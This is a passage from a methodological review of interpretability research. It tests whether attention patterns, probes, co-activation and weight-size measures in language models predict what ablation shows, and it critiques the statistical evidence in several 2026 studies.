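3. Ablate the selected heads together, and compare the damage with ablating random heads from the same layers and with ablating every head in those layers.

Step 1 needs no labels. For each head, Xu collects the outputs on 2,000 sequences, decomposes them into perpendicular directions, and finds the share p_i of their total squared size along each direction. The participation ratio is then

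PR = exp(−sum of p_i ln p_i)

PR is 2 if a head's outputs spread evenly over two directions, about 1.4 if 90 percent lies along one and 10 percent along the other, and 1 if the head writes in the same direction whatever the input. A head's score is the sum of PR − 1 over the saved checkpoints, each weighted by the increase in the logarithm of the tokens seen.

Step 2 computes a head's selectivity, which is its attention to the position the task requires divided by its average attention to other positions. In the small model that recalls a code word, one head put 27 percent of its attention on the code word and an average of about 0.3 percent on each other token, a selectivity of about 90. For induction, Xu keeps heads with a selectivity of at least 50.

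The table gives accuracy on 2,000 induction sequences of random tokens.

| Model | Heads ablated | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo-1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

A few heads were necessary in all three models, but the margins are based on few correct answers. Ablating these heads reduced OLMo-1B from 20 correct sequences to one. In OLMoE, ablating random heads cut accuracy by almost three-quarters, which Xu attributes to other induction-related heads in the same layers.

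The random controls are also questionable. Xu reports the same three control figures for a separate test that ablated eight or nine previous-token heads, mostly in other layers. Controls matched to each test would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so at least one test probably used controls drawn for the other. When Xu drew eight more random sets to match a larger, 11-head version of the Pythia-1B circuit, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 28.3 percent. The original draw had given 36 percent, nine times the intact model's accuracy, and Xu found no explanation.

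In ordinary web text, at positions where the next word had already appeared in the text, ablating OLMoE's four induction heads changed accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers.

The pattern screen was better than the label-free ranking at finding heads that affect accuracy. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed the induction screen, and ablating all of them lowered accuracy from 3.7 percent to zero. Only three of the 11 were among the top 30 in the label-free ranking, which orders heads by participation ratio, and ablating that ranking's top six left accuracy at 2.1 percent. A varied output suggests that a head responds to its input, but it does not identify the task the head serves.

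Screening for one pattern can still miss heads that the model needs for the task. Ablating the previous-token heads lowered induction accuracy to between 0 and 0.3 percent in all three larger models, because induction heads use the previous-token heads' output to find the right position. The duplicate-token heads in OLMoE are another example of needed heads that such screening can miss.

Xu also reports that 17 to 19 percent of heads do specialised work in three models of 124 to 410 million parameters. The count covers only the top 20.8 percent of heads in each model (30 of 144 in the two smaller models and 80 of 384 in the largest). Between 81 and 93 percent of those heads fitted a known pattern, so the result had to fall a little below 20.8 percent. A count by a different rule gave between 4.7 and 27.3 percent in the three larger models. Neither count used ablation, so neither estimates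 the share of functional heads.

### Heads that are active together

Heads that become active on the same inputs might form a circuit. Xu tested this by recording each head's largest attention weight on 2,000 inputs and marking whether it was above or below that head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate which heads tend to have high weights on the same inputs, and clustered the heads into groups. The choice among possible groupings relied partly on known attention patterns, so the method was not fully label-free.

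In each test, Xu ablated one group and compared the effects with those of ablating five random sets of the same size. A group passed this "closure" test if ablating it raised the loss and lowered both the accuracy and the correct token's logit, and if at least one of these changes was larger than for the random sets.

| Model | Text | Heads in group | Change in loss, group | Change in loss, random sets |
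|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Random tokens | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia-1B | Random tokens | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo-1B | Ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia-1B | Ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE | Ordinary text | 22 | −1.05 | −0.16 |

The first four groups passed, but on random tokens they beat the average random set by only about two standard deviations, and five random sets are too few to rule out chance. The gap was much larger for OLMo-1B on ordinary text, at 36 standard deviations. However, Xu's protocol draws the random heads for that test from the whole model, while the group was entirely in the first two layers, so some of the gap may reflect depth.

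The Pythia-1B result on ordinary text depends heavily on the metric. Ablating the heads barely changed the loss, but the right token's logit fell from 12.19 to 9.19. Xu attributes this to later layers rebuilding most of what the heads contributed. A simpler possibility is that the heads raise many logits by a similar amount, which would have little effect on the softmax output. Accuracy did fall, from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, so the group matters, but the drop in a single logit overstates how much. Xu recommends the right token's logit as the main measure, but a logit difference would avoid this problem.

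OLMoE was the exception. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative subnetworks in each layer. Clustering over all the inputs found no useful groups of heads, so Xu first sorted the inputs by which subnetworks they used. One set of 637 inputs then gave a group of 22 heads. The grouping from that set matched known attention patterns better than groupings from ten random divisions of the inputs.

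Ablating those heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the inputs where Xu had found them and by 1.25 on the others, so by this measure they made the model's predictions worse. The heads were not inert, since removing them changed the loss several times as much as removing random heads did.

Other measures gave different results. On the 637 inputs, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52 and accuracy hardly changed. Xu describes the fall as the wrong direction for a circuit, but under Xu's own criteria a falling logit counts as damage. In this one mixture-of-experts model, a convincing statistical grouping did not identify heads that lowered the loss, but the test does not establish that the method fails on such models in general.

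### Function before the pattern, and a pattern before function

Xu also tested whether a head's pattern and its function appear at the same time. Xu picked heads by their pattern at the end of training and ablated them at earlier checkpoints. The last column compares the resulting change in accuracy with the change from ablating random heads, in standard deviations of the random results. A selectivity of 30 is the threshold for assigning a head to a pattern.

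| Model | Training tokens seen | Heads chosen by final pattern | Selectivity at that point | Accuracy against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | Previous token | 74 | +1.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 2 billion | Start of text | 3.1 | −1.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion | Start of text | 0.6 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | Start of text | 4.6 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE | 838 billion | Start of text | 187 | −5.8 |

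OLMo-1B already depended on the heads that would become its start-of-text heads when they still attended less to the start of the text than to the average other position. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the start-of-text heads rose sixfold between 419 and 838 billion training tokens, while the damage from ablating them stayed about the same. In Pythia-1B, ablating the previous-token heads lowered the loss, even though their attention patterns were sharp.

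The early heads may have done a different job at first. The test measures overall accuracy, so it cannot distinguish a head that already does its final job from one that does something else useful and changes later. The previous-token heads may have developed their attention pattern before the model needed them, if the later heads that use their output had not yet formed. In both cases, a head's attention pattern at one checkpoint did not reliably show whether the model needed the head at that time.

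### Features that a probe can read

In their test of a truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely each feature's vector aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by the average absolute gradient of the True/False margin with respect to the feature's activation. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated 16 features at a time. The table also gives the relative shift in the probe's own reading.

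| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Shift in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, weighted by activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The gradient alone did no better than the probe's weights, and both ignore how active a feature is. Tiwari and colleagues did not test gradient times activation, which would correct for this. A learned selection that took activation into account produced the best set. That set did nearly as well as removing the probe's whole direction from the stream, which flipped 18.1 percent of answers.

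In one test of the shared features, 90 answers flipped, 86 of them from True to False. Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". The imbalance arises partly because the intact model answered "True" on 710 of the 800 statements, so it had more True answers to flip. Even so, 12 percent of the True answers flipped, compared with 4 percent of the False ones.

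The share of answers that flipped rose to 31 percent with the top 96 shared features ablated, then fell to 10 percent with all 126 ablated, because ablating the last 30 pushed the margin the other way. A large set of functional components can therefore look nearly inert when ablated together if their effects cancel.

### Readable from the start, but hard to steer

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints during each model's training. On four kinds of task, the probes were trained to read the variable that decides the answer. Their ROC AUC was at least 0.99 from step 1,000 of 143,000 onwards.

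Xun then added the probe's direction to the residual stream, a method called steering, and measured how far the right answer's logit moved relative to its strongest rival. As a control, Xun added random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no more effect than the random ones. It hurt in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helped in one.

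About two of 48 results would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of real effects, although the four harmful ones cluster early in training. The data show no lasting causal effect, so they do not support the delay suggested by the title, which refers to representations becoming readable before they become causal. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases that fitted the ordering analysis, but the probes were already near their ceiling at the first checkpoint, so the analysis could not have shown a causal effect coming first.

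The size of the added vector makes the null result harder to interpret. Xun added a vector of length 1 every time. In the largest model, the stream's typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 over training, so the added vector was 26 times the typical component at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun found flat results at several strengths, which is evidence against the vector's size alone explaining the null result. But the largest effect anywhere was 0.016 logits, while random directions typically moved the two largest models by about 0.03, so the experiment could not have detected a small real effect in those models.

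The model learned to use the information. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the ROC AUC of its own answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91. So the computation probably relied on something other than the direction the probe found.

### How good a probe has to be

A better probe may be more likely to find a direction the model uses. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, asked models factual questions, objected to correct answers, and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong one. For each question that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in. They averaged these differences to get a capitulation direction. They tested it on questions left out of the calculation and set a minimum ROC AUC of 0.70 before collecting data.

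They then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer.

| Model | ROC AUC of direction | Answers switched, intact | Change after removal (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect, reducing switching by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality, not statistical significance, predicts causal relevance, since the 0.632 direction also scored well above the shuffled-label level.

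Three models are a small sample for that conclusion, and the effects do not rise steadily with the ROC AUC. The interval for the 1.5B model includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the test cannot rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is stronger evidence of no effect. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.720, but Aamir and Bin Adil deferred its ablation. Removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have been a closer control than removing a weak direction from a smaller model.

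The direction may partly reflect the objection's wording. Each question appeared once with each of four objection styles, so a case of giving in and a case of holding firm on the same question always involved different styles. Directions computed within each style pointed roughly the same way, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation.

### Heads that matter but do not carry the computation

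Even a head that passes both an ablation test and a probe test may not do what its label suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters through four tests:

1. Does ablating the head harm one kind of task more than others?
2. Can a probe read the task from the head's output?
3. After ablation, does restoring the head's original output on the same prompt repair the damage?
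4. Does copying the head's output into a different prompt make the model perform the first prompt's computation?

Quirke's main example is clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cut its probability to about 15 percent of the original. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head, 0.0, over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage caused by ablating it, while restoring it only over the answer repaired 6 percent.

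Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the first increase does not show that the head transferred addition. The head was carrying something general about the prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer whichever operation the source prompt used.

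Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. In four cases copying had almost no effect, in one it lowered the source answer's log-probability, and in three the controls had as large an effect. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

The third test adds less evidence than it seems to. Restoring a head's original output at every position would undo the ablation, so a successful repair shows at which positions the head matters, but not what it computes. The fourth test is much harder to pass. A head may fail it, for example, because it performs only part of a computation shared by several heads, or because the target prompt's instructions override the copied output.

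Two positive controls address the second possibility. Adding a direction known to carry a task raised success on an ambiguous prompt from 27 to 80 percent, but the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the prompt's instruction 94 percent of the time, but in only one of three training runs. Quirke therefore does not claim that the large models lack a transferable state.

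These heads fail the transfer test, but that does not make them inert. Ablating head 0.0 harms clock arithmetic, although it would be wrong to call it an "addition head".

### Large weights that do nothing useful

Weight size is another common sign of importance. Anthropic researchers tested it in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They rewrote the model as about 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the direct influence of one interpretable unit on another through the residual stream. The units were tokens, positions, learned features and output logits.

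The stream has 256 dimensions, but the vocabulary alone has 4,096 tokens, so the units have to share directions and some end up connected by accident. For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers call this an interference weight, meaning it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

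They scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is ablated, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions in either direction:

effectiveness = ½ × average over inputs of Var_p(a)

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, and Var_p is the probability-weighted variance that conditional co-ablation also uses. Suppose one weight adds 2 logits to a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3. Their scores are about 0.0002 and 0.026, so the weight with the smaller contribution is about 130 times as effective.

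Weight size was a poor guide to helpfulness overall. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and made sense, but few of the largest weights for the "IN" feature were helpful. Effectiveness was a better guide. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, and within each kind of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Pruning by weight size raised the loss more at every level.

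The researchers define interference weights as weights that do not lower the loss, so a weight's effect on the loss identifies them partly by definition. Their earlier toy model gave a more independent test because they knew the intended circuit, and a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit. The language model has no known circuit to check against. The evidence there is that filtering by helpfulness removed implausible links such as "utions" and left upper-case continuations of "IN".

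The measurement also requires a lot of computation. A single virtual weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding its average sign took up to a billion tokens of text. Even in this tiny model, the researchers could not compute helpfulness for every virtual weight. In a sample of 7,765, about 48 percent had positive average helpfulness. If that share holds across all virtual weights, the model has far more helpful virtual weights than actual parameters, and removing the interference would not leave a small circuit.

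### Different heads for the same task

A component that matters in one trained model may not matter in another that performs the same task. Xu trained the code-word model six times from different random starting weights. In one run, the label-free ranking picked out four heads in the first layer, and in the other five it picked out heads in the last three of the eight layers. A change of layer is a real difference, unlike a change of head number within a layer.

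Xu then ablated each of two runs' heads in the other run's model.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy in run 1 | Accuracy in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Run 1's four heads, first layer | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Run 2's four heads, last two layers | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads, last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |

Run 2 depended on both groups, although the ranking had picked out only its late heads. Xu concludes that the two runs share the same four first-layer heads. If the runs are independent, an exact match of four heads out of 16 has a 1 in 1,820 chance. Run 2 is more likely to be sensitive to losing almost any four first-layer heads. Ablating random first-layer heads would have tested this, but Xu's control for run 2 used heads from the last two layers.

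The circuit was much more stable within a single model. When a 124-million-parameter model switched from one collection of web text to another partway through training, the same five induction heads passed the screen before and after the switch. Researchers can therefore reuse ablation labels while a model continues training on similar text, but they need new labels for each newly trained model.

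The table lists each sign of function and what it was tested against.

| Sign of function | Tested against | When it held |
|---|---|---|
| Varied outputs over training (Xu) | Group ablation | Found the code-word heads in one run, but missed 8 of 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M |
| Attention pattern in a trained model (Xu) | Group ablation | Held for induction in every model tested, with a weaker control in OLMoE |
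| Attention pattern during training (Xu) | Ablation at checkpoints | Failed in both directions early in training |
| Heads active together (Xu) | Group ablation | Held in two dense models; mixed in OLMoE |
| Alignment with a probe (Tiwari and colleagues) | Feature ablation | Weak alone; stronger when weighted by activation |
| Size of the output gradient (Tiwari and colleagues) | Feature ablation | Weak alone; stronger combined with probe alignment |
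| Probe accuracy during training (Xun) | Steering | Failed in 47 of 48 cases |
| Probe accuracy for capitulation (Aamir and Bin Adil) | Removing the direction | Held at 0.778; no clear effect at 0.632 or 0.710 |
| Ablation, decoding and repair together (Quirke) | Transfer to another prompt | Failed in all eight cases |
| Size of a virtual weight (Transformer Circuits Thread) | Change in loss | Held for some features, but unreliable overall |
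| Effectiveness of a virtual weight (Transformer Circuits Thread) | Change in loss | Held for the most effective weights |
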